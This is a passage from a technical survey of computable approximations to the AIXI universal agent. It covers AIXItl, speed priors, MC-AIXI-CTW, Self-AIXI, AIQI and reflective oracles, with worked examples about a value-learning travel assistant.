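Such proofs can exist because AIXI's value, before division by the probability of the history, can be approximated from below. A program can run this approximation for a fixed number of steps and output the reward found so far as its estimate, which never overstates the value. With enough steps, the estimate gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable value.

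### The cost

Each cycle takes time of order *t* × 2^*l*. A limit of *l* = 100 bits allows programs about as long as a dozen characters of text, and there are roughly 1.3 × 10^30 of them. If each runs for a million steps on a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second, one cycle takes 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe. Each extra bit doubles the time. The actual time may be shorter because AIXI*tl* only runs programs that have a proof, but Hutter's theorem does not guarantee a shorter time.

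The proof search happens once, before the first cycle, and takes time of order *l*<sub>P</sub>² × 2^(*l*<sub>P</sub>). A proof has to mention the program it is about, so *l*<sub>P</sub> is larger than *l*, and Hutter expects it to be much larger. Even if *l*<sub>P</sub> is only 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, which is very short for a formal proof, the search takes about 10^307 steps.

Hutter uses encryption to show how much AIXI's definition leaves out by ignoring computing time. A program that decrypts a message by finding the prime factors of the public key is short, so AIXI needs little data to learn it, but the program is extremely slow. AIXI*tl* could in theory find the factors during its set-up, though Hutter acknowledges that no practical set-up time would be enough.

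What fits into 100 bits depends on the reference machine. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) propose measuring program length on a machine that already has access to all existing information. On such a machine, a short program can output the whole text of *Hamlet* by downloading it. A capable agent might also be short if it could call existing software, although the calls would use up some of its *t* steps.

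### In what sense AIXI*tl* is optimal

Hutter's theorem covers every program that is at most *l* bits long, needs at most *t* steps per cycle, and has a proof of at most *l*<sub>P</sub> bits that it never overestimates its own value. After every history, AIXI*tl*'s estimate of its own value is at least as high as that of any such program. This follows directly from AIXI*tl* choosing the highest estimate.

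The theorem compares claims, so it does not guarantee that AIXI*tl* collects at least as much reward as the programs it chooses among. Suppose program P has a value of 0.5 and outputs exactly that as its claim, so AIXI*tl* follows it in the first cycle. In the second cycle, P outputs a claim of 0, although its value is still 0.5. The proof allows this because a claim may be too low. Program Q now outputs a claim of 0.1, which is its exact value, so AIXI*tl* switches to Q and loses 0.4. Hutter raises the related problem that each program must be able to continue what another one started. In chess, it is hard to take over someone else's game halfway through, but changing players between games does no harm.

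AIXI*tl* can also miss good programs. A program may find good actions quickly but need far too long to justify a high estimate of its value. Or it may never overstate its value, but the shortest proof of this may be longer than *l*<sub>P</sub>, or no proof may exist.

Leike constructs a reference machine on which no program passes. Let the formal system be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and let *q* be a program that searches for a contradiction in it. If arithmetic is consistent, *q* runs forever, but Kurt Gödel showed that arithmetic cannot then prove its own consistency. In cycle *k*, Leike's machine runs *q* for *k* steps. If *q* stopped, the machine would output a claimed value of 2, above the maximum of 1. Since *q* never stops, the machine always behaves like an ordinary one. But a proof that some program never overstates its value on this machine would also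 prove that *q* runs forever, and therefore that arithmetic is consistent. No such proof exists, so AIXI*tl* has no program to follow, however large *t*, *l* and *l*<sub>P</sub> are.

This machine is contrived, but its existence means that AIXI*tl* approaches AIXI only under some assumption about the proof system. Hutter expected AIXI*tl* to converge to AIXI "in some sense" as all three limits grow. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* says more specifically that a value approximable from below can be used to show convergence, depending on how strong the proof system is.

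Leike calls AIXI*tl* "needlessly complicated". Since near-optimal AIXI is limit computable, a designer can compute successive estimates for as long as the hardware allows and act on the latest one. This method needs no proofs, and it converges. Hutter defends proofs by arguing that they can establish a high value without running the short, slow programs that contribute most to it. But AIXI*tl* searches for its proofs by blind enumeration, which takes far more computation than the proofs could save on any realistic task.

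*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) goes back to averaging over environments but writes them in a language in which every program terminates. The agent then needs no time or length limit, because a computer can calculate the infinite average to any desired accuracy. Comparing two actions with exactly equal values could still run forever, so Katayama adds random digits to the far end of each prior weight, which makes the choice computable with probability 1. The agent covers more environments than one with fixed limits, but Katayama's results concern computability, not speed.

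### Levin search

AIXI*tl* relies on proofs because there is no quick way to check whether an action is good. When answers are easy to check, as with the factors of a number, Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, is enough. It runs all programs in parallel, gives a program of ℓ bits a fraction 2^−ℓ of the computing time, and checks every answer that comes out. If a 20-bit program finds the answer and checks it in 1,000 steps, the search takes at most about 2^20 × 1,000 steps, or a billion. If the shortest such program has 100 bits, the bound is about 10^33 steps.

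Levin search can be slower than the best program by a factor of 2^ℓ, where ℓ is that program's length. This factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so in theory Levin search is as fast as the best program up to a constant factor. Hutter's guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* says that the constants are too large to use the method in this form. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), Hutter replaces the factor 2^ℓ with 5. His algorithm searches for proofs that some faster program computes the same function within a stated time, and runs the fastest program found so far. However, it adds a fixed start-up time that is even larger than the factor it removes.

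Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002) made a version of universal search practical. Hutter reports that it solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks.

### Priors that penalise running time

In Levin search, one more bit of program length costs as much as doubling the running time. A speed prior applies a similar penalty to beliefs, so that slow explanations of the data get less weight. Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed it and added a second:

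$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)\approx\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{\text{time}(p,x)},\qquad S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{\text{time}(p,x)}$$

The sums run over the programs *p* that print the string *x*, and time(*p*, *x*) is the number of steps *p* takes to print it. The ≈ sign means equal up to a constant factor. Schmidhuber's prior, *S*<sub>Fast</sub>, penalises length twice as heavily as Solomonoff's, while *S*<sub>Kt</sub> differs from Solomonoff's only in dividing by running time.

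Filan and colleagues' results depend on whether a program can compute the source of the data in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length.

| | *S*<sub>Fast</sub> | *S*<sub>Kt</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the first *n* symbols, polynomial-time source without chance | order log *n* | order log *n* |
| Extra loss in the first *n* symbols, polynomial-time source with chance | no useful bound known | at most order √(*n* log *n*) |
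| Time to compute a string's probability, any string | exponential | doubly exponential |
| The same, for a string from a polynomial-time source without chance | polynomial | exponential |

The times are upper bounds for approximating *S*<sub>Fast</sub> and *S*<sub>Kt</sub> to within any chosen percentage. In both cases, the computer runs more and more programs until the rest can add very little. After *k* rounds, each about twice as long as the last, the remaining programs can add at most 2^−*k* to *S*<sub>Fast</sub> but up to 2/(*k* + 1) to *S*<sub>Kt</sub>, because there are so many long programs. For a string of ten symbols, ignoring smaller factors, the bounds are roughly 2^20 steps (about a million) for *S*<sub>Fast</sub> and 2^1024 steps (more than 10^308) for *S*<sub>Kt</sub>.

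Neither prior is computable in polynomial time, by a version of Putnam's diagonal argument. If one were, a polynomial-time program could use it to print a sequence that the prior always predicts wrongly. This contradicts the fact that the prior makes only about log *n* errors on sequences printed by polynomial-time programs.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) proves that general prediction of this kind would be feasible given an efficient test that separates strings with a short, fast program from strings with no short program at all. But such a test could also distinguish the output of the random-number generators used in encryption from true randomness. An efficient general predictor could also predict those generators, so it cannot exist if secure encryption does.

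### Proving claims about uncertain utility

Hutter defines AIXI*tl* for rewards. We can turn it into a value learner by replacing the reward in each claim with the blended utility from Dewey's formula. A program then needs a proof that it never overstates how well it will satisfy uncertain utility functions.

AIXI*tl* favours actions whose benefits are easy to establish. For the travel assistant, booking the coach had an expected utility of 0.7 and asking first had 0.9. A program that books the coach only has to establish how likely the person is to care about price. A program that asks has to work out how likely each answer is, how each would change the probabilities of the utility functions, and what it would book afterwards. If the program that asks can justify a claim of only 0.6 within *t* steps, AIXI*tl* books the coach without asking.

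Step 3 of the procedure must also change if utilities can be negative. It gives a program that runs out of time a default claim of 0, which is safe only if no future is worth less than 0. If utilities can go as low as −10, the default has to be −10.

Convergence is harder to preserve because it relies on a value that can be approximated from below, and estimates of a blended utility can fall. Suppose the computer has found utility functions that fit the evidence and have a total weight of 0.5. Functions with weight 0.4 give a history a score of 1, and those with weight 0.1 give it 0, so the estimate is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the computer then finds functions with another 0.3 of weight that score the history at 0, the estimate falls to 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

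A program that reported 0.8 would overstate its value. If the only known bound on the total weight is that it is at most 1, the highest value the program can safely report is 0.4. This may stay below the true value however long the program runs, so larger limits may not bring the agent's choices closer to the ideal ones. A finite pool of computable utility functions with a computable evidence rule avoids this particular problem.

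### How a time penalty changes the likely values

A speed prior has a different effect. Filan and colleagues deal only with prediction, but a designer could use the prior's penalty on running time to weight explanations of a person's choices. Suppose two programs reproduce everything the travel assistant has seen a person do. One works out what the person would choose after careful thought. It is 10 bits long and takes *n*² steps to reproduce *n* symbols of behaviour. The other is a list of rules of thumb that is 20 bits long and takes *n* steps. (Real programs would be far longer, but only the difference in length matters.) The table shows the approximate odds between the two programs.

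| Prior | After 100 symbols | After 10,000 symbols | After 100 million symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's | 1,000 to 1 for careful thought | 1,000 to 1 for careful thought | 1,000 to 1 for careful thought |
| *S*<sub>Kt</sub> | 10 to 1 for careful thought | 10 to 1 for rules of thumb | 100,000 to 1 for rules of thumb |
| *S*<sub>Fast</sub> | 10,000 to 1 for careful thought | 100 to 1 for careful thought | 100 to 1 for rules of thumb |

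The odds change even though both programs fit the data equally well throughout. Filan and colleagues prove more generally that, under *S*<sub>Kt</sub>, a program loses all its influence as the data grow if it becomes ever slower relative to some program that fits the data. The assistant therefore becomes more confident that the person follows rules of thumb, although nothing it has seen favours that explanation.

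The two programs might first disagree when a relative of the person falls ill. The program that follows the rules selects the coach because it is the cheapest trip, while the one that models careful thought selects the flight. The assistant can discard the wrong program if it sees what the person chooses, but if it has to book before it can ask, it books the coach.

A time penalty is reasonable for predicting behaviour, since people have limited time to decide and a very slow program is probably a poor model of how they decide. The penalty is harder to defend for values, because what someone would want after long reflection may take much more computation to work out than any decision they have actually made. A designer could apply the penalty only to beliefs about the world and weight utility functions by length alone. The agent would then have to run the slow utility functions itself, and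 under AIXI*tl*'s limits it could count only the part of their scores that it can justify in *t* steps.

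## Approximation by smaller model classes, sampling and trained networks

A designer who lacks the computing power to search through all short programs, as AIXI*tl* does, can average over a much smaller class of environments. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) uses a class regular enough for a computer to average over it exactly and quickly. Its agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, predicts by context tree weighting (CTW) and plans by random, or Monte Carlo (MC), sampling. Running on a workstation with eight processor cores, it learned several small games from its percepts alone.

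### Averaging over context trees

The agent receives its percepts as strings of bits and predicts one bit at a time. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees. To predict with a tree, a computer reads the latest bits, newest first, until they lead to a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit is 1. In one of Veness and colleagues' examples, every history that ends in 10 leads to a leaf that holds 0.3. Branches may differ in length, but none may exceed a fixed context depth *D*.

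If *a* zeros and *b* ones have followed a leaf's context so far, the leaf assigns probability (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1) to the next bit being 1. As in AIXI, simpler hypotheses start with more weight, and a tree whose shape takes ℓ bits to write down gets weight 2^−ℓ. With *D* = 2, the tree in the example takes three bits, so its weight is 1/8.

There are already 458,330 trees of depth five or less, and each further level roughly squares the number. Context tree weighting averages over all of them without listing them. It stores one large tree with counts at every node and calculates, for each node *n* above the deepest level,

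$$P_n=\tfrac12 K_n+\tfrac12 P_{n0}P_{n1}.$$

*K*ₙ is the probability that the counts at *n* alone give to the bits seen in that context, and *n*0 and *n*1 are the two branches below it. At the deepest level, *P*ₙ is *K*ₙ. Half the weight covers all trees that stop at *n*, and the other half covers all trees that use one more bit of the past. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path through the tree, so the update takes about *D* steps, while direct averaging would take on the order of 2^(2^*D*).

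With *D* = 1, there are two trees, one that ignores the past and one that uses the last bit. Suppose the history is 01010, the alternating sequence on which Laplace's rule never does better than chance, and the initial 0 serves only as context. The tree that ignores the past gives the other four bits a probability of 3/128. The tree that uses the last bit gives them 9/64, six times as much. The mixture then predicts a 1 with a probability of 11/14, or about 0.79.

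The full agent keeps a separate context tree for each bit of the percept. In its largest test, a percept had 24 bits and the context depth was 96, so each percept changed about 2,600 nodes, regardless of how many cycles had passed.

### Planning by simulation

In the same test, the agent had four actions, 65,536 possible observations and a planning horizon of four cycles. Exact planning would have to cover more than 10^21 futures, even ignoring differences in reward. MC-AIXI-CTW simulates a few hundred of them, drawing each percept from its own predictions.

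Each simulation starts from the present and passes through the futures that earlier simulations have already visited. At every decision, the search picks the action with the highest score,

$$\text{average}(a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T_a}}.$$

The average is the reward from action *a* in earlier simulations, scaled to between 0 and 1. *T* is the number of simulations that have reached this decision, *T*ₐ is the number that took action *a*, and *C* is a constant. With *C* = 1, an action with an average of 0.6 after 90 trials scores 0.83, while one with an average of 0.5 after 10 trials scores 1.18, so the search tries the less-tested action again. When a simulation reaches a new situation, it takes random actions up to the horizon. The search then uses the total reward to update the averages along the simulated path. As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge to the result of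 exact planning up to that horizon.

During a simulation, the agent updates its context trees as if the percepts were real, then reverses the updates. Its plans can therefore take into account what it would learn, just as AIXI tried action B to find out which program was running. But the agent only counts benefits that arrive before the horizon, which was between 2 and 12 cycles in the tests. Veness and colleagues therefore added random actions, which AIXI's formula does not need, and made them rarer over time.

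### The test games

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine games without giving it the rules. In Tiger, one door hides a tiger (a reward of −100) and another hides gold (+10). Listening gives a reward of −1 and the right answer 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, the agent starts seated, can hear the tiger only while seated, and must stand up before opening a door, but the gold is worth +30. The table lists the resources the agent used when it played optimally or nearly so.

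| Game | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid with a hidden position | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| Noughts and crosses against a random player | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased player | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
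| Kuhn poker, with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The best possible average in Kuhn poker is 1/18, or about 0.056. In Extended Tiger, the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97 when Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler planner, which tries each first action and then plays at random. In most other games the simpler planner did about as well as the tree search, and they suggest that their games demanded little planning over several steps.

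The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states. The agent observed only 16 bits describing nearby walls, visible ghosts, the sight and smell of food, and whether a power pill was active. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors. Its performance improved with more experience and more simulations, but nobody knows how far it was from the best possible.

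### What a fixed context depth leaves out

In the Pac-Man test, each cycle adds 26 bits to the history: 2 for the action, 16 for the observation and 8 for the reward. A context of 96 bits therefore covers fewer than four cycles. If a ghost went round a corner five moves ago, no tree in the class can use that fact as context. Older events affect predictions only through the counts of how often a 1 or a 0 followed each short context.

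A deeper context tree can capture longer patterns, but it may need much more data to learn them. Suppose a door opens every thousandth cycle. A program that counts to a thousand is short, so AIXI would need little data to learn the rule. A context tree has to look back a thousand cycles and, if the percepts in between vary, learn each variation separately. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

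Their guarantee is correspondingly limited to environments where the next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent cycles, in a way that never changes. If the context is deep enough, the agent's total squared prediction error over *n* cycles grows only like log *n*. If the environment also allows recovery from every mistake, an agent that runs long enough should achieve an average reward close to the best possible. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for the reward claim is not completely rigorous.

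MC-AIXI-CTW pursues rewards, but a designer could make it a value learner by scoring each simulated future with the blended utility from Dewey's formula. The utility function could use the whole history, whereas the context trees could use only the recent part. If a traveller had said fifty cycles ago that only speed matters, the agent could therefore value speed but predict the traveller's behaviour as if the remark had never been made. The agent would also see no benefit in asking a question if the answer would arrive only after the planning horizon.

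### Finite world models

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) keeps a much richer class of environments, consisting of all programs with a fixed amount of memory. These programs may make random choices, but they must declare their memory in advance and cannot call themselves. Their loops are limited in the same way as those of Leshem's primitive-recursive programs, so they always finish.

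Hibbard justifies this class with an argument from physics. Seth Lloyd calculated that the observable universe can hold at most 10^120 bits, a limit that grows with the square of its age. Hibbard concludes that 10^124 bits will be enough for the next trillion years, and that an agent doesn't need models with infinite memory.

The agent uses the single most probable program as its model. It scores each program by multiplying the probability the program gives to the history by 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length. Finding the best program takes finitely many steps. Suppose a program that simply lists the percepts so far is 500 bits long. It gives the history a probability of 1, so its score is 2^−500. Any longer program scores less, because its probability for the history cannot exceed 1. The agent therefore only has to check programs of up to 500 bits. This proof fills a gap left by *Model-based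 Utility Functions*, in which Hibbard wrote that there was no known algorithm for finding the best program.

The physics contributes less to the result than Hibbard suggests. The result holds because every program in the class halts, which also makes Katayama's agent computable. The proof does not use the figure of 10^124 bits or any other memory limit shared by all the programs. The physics only gives a reason to believe that the class leaves out nothing important.

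The same physics applies to the agent. Its search takes time exponential in the length of the history, and Hibbard concedes that an agent inside a finite universe could not carry it out. The search's growing demands also make the method consistent with the diagonal argument. Some computable sequence defeats the agent's predictions, but a program that produced it by repeating the agent's search would need more and more memory, so that program lies outside the model class.

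Because the programs can make random choices, the most probable program may differ from the true one even after unlimited data, but Hibbard shows that, under certain conditions, the two come to behave very similarly. As in Hibbard's earlier design, the agent learns a model of the world but not what people value.

### Self-AIXI

Another way to save computation is to stop planning. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps AIXI's mixture over environments and adds a mixture over the policies it might be following. It values each action by assuming that it takes that action now and then behaves as the second mixture predicts, and it chooses the action with the highest value. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to how people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

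The earlier example with actions A and B shows how a wrong self-model can mislead the agent. A always pays 0.4, while B pays nothing under a program with weight 1/4 and 1 under a program with weight 1/8. With two cycles left, AIXI starts with B. Suppose Self-AIXI is certain that it always plays A in the final cycle. Starting with B is then worth 1/4 × 0.4 + 1/8 × 1.4 = 0.275, and starting with A is worth 0.3. It therefore plays A, which fits its belief about itself, and never sees B pay 1, after which it would have chosen B again.

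*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that Catt and colleagues proved convergence to AIXI's behaviour under additional assumptions. One crucial assumption is that the agent's own policy is among the policies it considers. This is an example of the grain of truth requirement, which says that an agent's beliefs must give positive weight to what is actually the case. The requirement is hard to meet here because the agent's policy depends on the beliefs that must include it.

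Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, regard some of the other assumptions as unjustified. They add occasional random actions to Self-AIXI so that it doesn't get stuck repeating its past behavior, and they prove without those assumptions that the modified agent becomes near-optimal in the long run. The agent is still incomputable, because with a universal mixture over environments, Self-AIXI has to predict the same percepts as AIXI.

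### AIQI

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, does without the model of the environment as well. The name is short for Universal AI with Q-Induction, and Q is the usual symbol for the value of taking an action in a given situation. AIQI learns these values directly by predicting its return, a weighted average of its rewards over the next *H* cycles. In each cycle, it does the following:

1. For each action, predict the probability of every possible return, given the history and that action.
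2. Calculate the expected return of each action.
3. Take the action with the highest expected return, except that with a small probability τ, pick an action at random.
4. Receive the next percept and add it to the history.

The agent learns an action's return only after *H* cycles, so the most recent returns are always missing. Kim and Lee solve this with *N* predictors that take turns, where *N* is at least *H*. Suppose *H* = 3 and *N* = 5. In cycle 21, the agent uses the predictor that has recorded the returns for cycles 1, 6, 11 and 16. The return for cycle 16 covers the rewards up to cycle 18, so all four returns are known.

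Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually stays within epsilon of the best achievable value with probability 1 in every environment in the class, provided that the predictors have a grain of truth. With an epsilon of 0.1 and rewards that lose 10% of their weight per cycle, the agent can achieve this by acting at random once in 1,000 cycles, predicting returns over 66 cycles in steps of 0.001, and using 104 predictors.

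The proof first shows that AIQI's predictions come to match the returns its own behaviour brings. From then on, AIQI nearly always takes the best action given how it will behave later, so changing any single action gains very little. A long series of changes cannot gain much either, because discounting makes distant cycles negligible.

The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. Like the guarantee for the modified BayesExp, it also excludes the loss from falling into a trap, which is a serious gap because AIQI never stops taking random actions. If one of two actions is always fatal and AIQI picks between them at random once in 1,000 cycles, it has a more than 99% chance of taking the fatal action within 10,000 cycles, even if it never chooses that action deliberately.

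AIQI can also fail when it learns from someone else's behaviour. Suppose a task takes three steps. The reward is 1 for taking action 1 every time, 0 for starting with action 1 and then deviating, and 0.2 for starting with anything else. The agent learns from the records of a person who, after starting with action 1, follows through only one time in ten. In these records, starting with action 1 earns an average reward of 0.1, which is less than 0.2, so AIQI avoids it. Kim and Lee prove that more records do not correct this kind of mistake. AIXI would avoid the mistake by learning how the task works. A designer who wanted AIQI to learn from recordings of people would have the same problem, because AIQI would judge each action by how well people had followed it up.

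AIQI is simpler than AIXI, but its general form is not computable. Kim and Lee provide the grain of truth with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. No ordinary program can replace it, because AIQI's predictors would then be computable and still learn every computable pattern in the returns, which the diagonal argument rules out.

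Kim and Lee also built a computable version, AIQI-CTW, which predicts returns with context trees. On three of Veness and colleagues' games, it did better than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time, since it runs no simulations. But the comparison allowed MC-AIXI-CTW little computation. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, MC-AIXI-CTW had 200 simulations per move, while Veness and colleagues needed 5,000 for near-optimal play. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with far more computation. They also set *N* equal to *H* in AIQI-CTW, which the theorem does not allow, so their guarantee does not cover the version they tested.

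### Networks trained on random programs

A computer cannot calculate Solomonoff's probabilities, but it can easily sample from them by choosing a program with coin tosses and running it. Grau-Moya and colleagues used this method in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They ran random programs under a time limit and trained a neural network to predict the outputs, without any real data, according to Ebtekar and colleagues.

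Such training moves the network's predictions towards the mixture's because a loss of −log₂ *p* for each symbol, where *p* is the probability the network gave that symbol, is lowest on average when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies. Suppose that only two programs print a string *x*. One is two bits long and continues with 0, and the other is three bits long and continues with 1. Coin tosses produce the shorter program twice as often, so two thirds of the training strings that begin with *x* continue with 0. A network that gives 0 a probability of 2/3 has an average loss of 0.92 bits per prediction, compared with 1 bit for a network that gives it 1/2. The network can learn this probability without identifying which programs print *x*.

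The time limit removes slow programs, so the network learns a computable mixture that lacks some patterns. Long programs are also a problem in practice, because coin tosses produce a particular 40-bit program only about once in a trillion tries, and a network that has never seen that program's output may not recognise it.

Later work has changed the training data and the target. Cowsik and colleagues (2026) improve the generator of random programs alongside the network. Shaw and colleagues (2026) train a network to approximate the minimum description length principle, which prefers the hypothesis that compresses the data best. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that good predictions on the training strings don't constrain what a network does on new ones. If these networks generalise well, their architecture and training method must be part of the reason.

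### Whether language models approximate AIXI

Ebtekar, of the research organisation AIXI Labs, and his co-authors write that there is evidence that frontier AI systems "roughly approximate" Solomonoff induction. Language models adapt to patterns within a single text, which some researchers compare to Bayesian updating. There is also evidence that networks favour simple functions. A wide network with random weights disproportionately often computes a function that a much narrower network could also compute. Ebtekar and colleagues note that narrow networks are not quite the same as short programs, and they leave open whether the preference extends to short programs of every kind.

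They also prove a theorem about Solomonoff induction with access to all existing information. If another predictor beats it by 1,000 bits on some data, that predictor's code must contain about 1,000 bits of information about the data that was not already available. The incomputable ideal is therefore hard to improve on, but the theorem does not show how close a given network comes to it.

Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* treats universal AI only as the endpoint of growing capability, which doesn't require today's systems to work like AIXI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines hardware, investment and better algorithms, grows about tenfold each year. Ten years of such growth would let AIXI*tl* search programs only 33 bits longer. If trained systems are approaching universal AI, they are not doing it by listing programs. Hutter co-authored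 both papers, so their agreement is not independent support for the idea.

Trained systems may be solving a different problem from AIXI's. Solomonoff's guarantee covers each computable sequence separately, whereas training lowers the average loss on a particular collection of data. Two networks can predict human text equally well and behave very differently on other data. Even a perfect predictor would not be AIXI, which also chooses every action by its expected future reward. Reward may shape a language model's weights during training, but this does not show that the finished model calculates expected reward when it acts.

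Good performance cannot settle whether a system approximates Solomonoff's predictor. Genewein and colleagues list feats that would be impossible without broad generalisation, such as moving a 500,000-line codebase to another programming language in under two weeks, but different methods can succeed at the same task. In Veness and colleagues' experiments, a rival called U-Tree, which builds its model by splitting situations with statistical tests, also did well in most games. The claim is also hard to refute because, as Sterkenburg observed, any computable predictor approximates Solomonoff's for some choice of reference machine and limits. It is easier to test in Grau-Moya and colleagues' set-up, where the designers fix both in advance.

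A language model that predicted people perfectly could solve only part of value learning. It could supply Dewey's *P*₁, the probabilities of possible futures, but the designer would still have to supply *P*₂, the rule for using people's words and actions as evidence about the right utility function.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it gives up | Cost | Surviving guarantee | Values or rewards |
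|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI*tl* | Long or slow programs, and those without a proof | Up to about *t* × 2^*l* steps per cycle | Its claimed value is at least that of any admitted program | Pursues rewards |
| Speed priors | Most of the weight of slow explanations | Exponential or worse for arbitrary data | Few errors on sequences from fast programs without chance | Only predicts |
| MC-AIXI-CTW | Patterns beyond the context depth, and distant consequences | About *D* steps per bit, plus simulations | Average prediction error tends to zero if only recent cycles matter | Pursues rewards |
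| Finite world models | Programs with unlimited memory | Exponential in the length of the history | Finds the most probable model | Pursues a utility function that the designer specifies |
| Self-AIXI with random actions | Planning | Incomputable with a universal mixture | Near-optimal in the long run, given a grain of truth | Pursues rewards |
| AIQI | Planning, the environment model, and reliable learning from others' behaviour | Incomputable in its general form | Near-optimal in the long run, given a grain of truth | Pursues rewards |
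| AIQI-CTW | The same as AIQI, plus patterns beyond the context depth | Predictions only, without simulations | None proved for the settings tested | Pursues rewards |
| Networks trained on random programs | Slow programs, and exact probabilities | Long training, then fast predictions | None for a particular string | Only predict |

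## Learning from people who also predict the agent

A value learner has to predict people, and people often act on what they expect the learner to do. A traveller who expects her assistant to book the cheapest trip whatever she says might exaggerate how much she cares about speed. Her answer depends partly on how the assistant works. This is a problem for AIXI because it considers only environments that a computer can approximate from below. AIXI's own policy is incomputable, so a world containing an accurate model of AIXI may not be among its hypotheses.

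### A person with a perfect model of AIXI

In the game of matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same moment. Suppose AIXI gets a reward of 1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ, and the other player, a person, wants them to differ. If she has a perfect model of AIXI, she can work out its next move and play the opposite. AIXI then loses every round, although a player who tossed the coin would win about half.

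AIXI never learns what the person predicting it is doing, because none of its hypotheses describes her correctly. If one did, AIXI would eventually expect to gain by deviating from its own best policy, which is a contradiction. The proof that AIXI is incomputable relies on the same contradiction, but with a program that rewards deviation in place of the person.

The example does not show that people are incomputable. The person in it has a perfect model of AIXI, which no real person can have because nobody can compute AIXI. Someone with only a rough idea of what a machine will do may be computable, and AIXI's hypotheses would then include her.

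Computable agents similarly fail to predict a person who runs their program and plays the opposite of its output, even though her behavior is then computable.

### When each player simulates the other

Now suppose that both players know each other's programs, and that each program starts by running the other to predict the other player's move. The agent's program runs the person's, which runs the agent's again, and so on, so neither player ever puts down a coin. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Jessica Taylor, compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to guess which cup holds the poison by reasoning about what his opponent thinks he thinks. Stopping after a few levels doesn't help for long, because a player who reasons one level further wins.

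Game theorists usually avoid the regress by assuming a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best reply to the others'. In a single round of matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability. But this assumption doesn't explain how players who start out ignorant of each other would come to play that way.

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied games that players know and repeat forever. They showed that if each player gives some positive probability to the policies the others really follow, and plays the best reply to its own beliefs, then play eventually comes close to an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than epsilon by changing policy. That positive probability is called the grain of truth. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of policies that includes the best replies to beliefs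 about that set.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The example starts with the set of policies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A player who is sure the other follows one of these policies should cooperate until the other seems likely to defect soon, then defect first. That policy is also in the set, so the set contains its own best replies. It no longer does if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

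Adding the missing best replies one at a time doesn't work in general. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that each addition changes the players' beliefs and therefore their best replies, and the new best replies may also be missing.

### What a reflective oracle answers

*Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano, introduced a hypothetical device, an oracle, that lets programs predict each other without running each other. The oracle takes questions of the form "Does machine *T*, given input *x*, output 1 with probability greater than *p*?" *T* may toss coins, and it may also consult the same oracle, which is why the oracle is called reflective.

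The oracle must answer yes if the machine outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, and no if the machine outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − *p*. If the probability of a 1 is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random. When a machine sometimes runs forever without any output, the oracle may also divide the missing probability between 0 and 1 in any way that keeps its answers consistent.

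The random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the machine would always output 1. But if the oracle answers with a fair coin toss, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules allow a random answer in that case.

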